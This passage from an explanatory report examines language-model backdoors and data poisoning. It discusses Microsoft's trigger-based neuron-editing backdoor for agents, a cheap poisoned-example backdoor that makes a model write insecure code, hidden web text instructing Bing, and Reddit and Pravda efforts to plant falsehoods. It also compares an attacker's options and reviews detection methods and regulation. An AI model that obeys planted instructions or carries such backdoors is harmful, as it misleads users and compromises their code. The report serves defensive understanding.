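Other allegations are less specific. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models. An AI system wrote that summary, which doesn't identify any model, trigger or false claim. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists a 2025 report that several models' answers matched Chinese state censorship and propaganda. The entry doesn't establish that an attacker planted a trigger.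 Slanted training text or a developer's own policy could also make a model unreliable on only a few political subjects, which could look like a semantic backdoor.

### What the absence of a case shows

Few people have looked for these backdoors outside the laboratory, and their searches were narrow. After reporting their attack to Hugging Face, Dong and colleagues checked the projects listed on a vulnerability-reporting platform, on the company's advice. They found no reports of backdoored adapters, but the platform could list only adapters that someone had already recognised as malicious.

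Microsoft has not seen attackers use a technique that its researchers demonstrated in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The technique edits fewer than ten rarely active neurons (individual units in the network) so that an agent runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears, such as a change of date. Microsoft's statement does not cover other ways of planting a backdoor. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, says that the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

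The value of finding no case depends on how likely people would have been to notice one. Suppose someone starts with a probability p that a model in public use contains an injected hallucination, and d is the probability that someone would have exposed it by now. If nobody has, the probability falls to

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

With p at 20 per cent, it falls to 2.4 per cent if d is 90 per cent, but only to 18 per cent if d is 10 per cent.

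The value of d should be high for an absurd claim about a popular subject in a major assistant, because many users would see it and some would post screenshots. The lack of a case is therefore good evidence against a backdoor of that kind. But d could be close to zero for a believable claim about an obscure company in an adapter that few people use.

Victims may also mistake a planted claim for an ordinary hallucination. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* describes a Minnesota solar company that sued Google for defamation after an AI Overview falsely stated that the company was under investigation and cited invented sources. The case shows no sign of an attacker, but a planted claim could have looked much the same from the outside.

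It is also impractical to screen thousands of adapters by running them when nobody knows the trigger, as Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. Their detector uses only the weights, and it correctly classified every test adapter for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Surveying public adapters with such a detector would be more informative than a lack of complaints, but no one appears to have published such a survey.

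Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial assistants, so they can't use tools such as Microsoft's scanner on them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, and that reliably detecting edited weights requires comparing them with the originals.

### Falsehoods that needed no backdoor

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Punto Informatico, when chatbots suggested that the article might be a joke, he added a line saying it wasn't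 satire, and they then treated it as serious. Anthropic's Claude did not present the claim as true.

The method does not always work. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked her first, the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He suspects that other web pages had strengthened his claim, including his BBC report, which explained that the claim was false.

Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie* describes how Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added an instruction to his website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Microsoft's Copilot then included this in its answers about him. The article gives this as an example of hidden web text, which a model can read but human visitors can't see.

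Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post false stories, hoping that AI companies will collect them as training data. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members posted that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President Vance bit him, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story for a time. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts clearly satirical.

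The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) calls this data poisoning, but the timing suggests that the AI found the posts through live search. The entry is dated 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which is probably too soon for a new model to have been trained on the posts. They may still end up in a later training set. However, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review their data before training, so poisoning a commercial model is much harder than posting a misleading paragraph.

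The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, may have had more success. According to the AI Incident Database, an audit by the company NewsGuard found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots cited Pravda pages as sources, which suggests that at least some of the claims came from live search. But DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and reported further signs that models have absorbed it. These findings come closest to showing that published falsehoods have changed a deployed model's weights.

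| Case | Planted false fact? | Separate trigger? | Did it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking | Yes | No | No, only what the chatbots read |
| Time-travel expert | Yes | No | No, only what Copilot read |
| Trump rabies story | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| Pravda network | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Malicious templates on Hugging Face | No, commands | In three of five models | No, only the text around the conversation |

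### Why an attacker might prefer a web page

Germain's preparations took 20 minutes, according to Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*, and he needed no access to a model. A page can also reach several companies' assistants at once. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* notes that AI search tools may rely on a single source, so an attacker may face no competition on an obscure subject. A false page can affect decisions as well as answers, since false news changed most of a trading agent's decisions without any change to its model.

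Businesses already do something similar. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 per cent of cases, drew on a company's ranking of itself as number one. He also found that an AI answer about a medical product relied on a fake study published by a company.

Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open model using ten poisoned examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. The backdoor made the model write code with a serious security flaw. Getting people to use a poisoned model is usually much harder than making one.

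People downloaded the five malicious repositories on Hugging Face 2,807 times before they were removed, according to 黃. Suppose a backdoored model had that many users, and each asked it ten questions a day. If 0.2 per cent of the questions were about battery suppliers and the backdoor worked 90 per cent of the time, the model would give about 50 false answers a day. At the same rate, an assistant that answers 100 million questions a day would receive 200,000 about battery suppliers. A web page would have to make only one in 4,000 of those answers false to match the backdoor's daily total.

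Some tampered files reach many people. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool. The fake had over 200,000 downloads (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). An attacker who can get people to run such a file can steal their passwords directly, but a false fact is profitable only if someone believes it and acts on it. This may help explain why the attackers caught on Hugging Face were spreading malware rather than false facts.

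### When a backdoor has the advantage

DuckDuckGo's summary no longer seems to contain the rabies story, and Google announced policy changes after criticism of its AI search, according to Jurnalul. When a false answer comes from a web page, people can check, correct or take down that page, but an injected hallucination has no source page.

This advantage is smaller if the assistant searches the web before answering and finds the truth. It is greatest for models that run offline, which many people download for privacy. A false web page can't affect such a model's answers unless the page was in the training data or someone pastes it into the conversation.

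A backdoor also gives an attacker more control over who receives the falsehood. A web page can target a subject, as the papers about the invented eye disease did, but anyone who asks about that subject may see the false claim. A backdoor can depend on a person's voice, an organisation's name or a date. An attacker could also poison a model that only one organisation uses. TechRadar suggests that AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are attractive targets because they often use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks.

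Finally, a backdoor stays in every copy of the weights. Hugging Face removed the five malicious repositories, but that didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. If the attackers had put a false claim in the weights, replacing the template would not have removed it.

Someone who wants to mislead the public quickly is therefore better off publishing a web page. A backdoor makes more sense for a dishonest supplier or employee who can already alter the model a chosen victim uses.

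### Who has to guard against poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components, which would include a poisoned base model. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test for backdoors.

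These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A general chatbot that recommends battery suppliers would not normally count as high-risk.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 advice on developing generative AI securely recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and track the data's origin when they know it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks also suggests that publishers provide hashes for their datasets.
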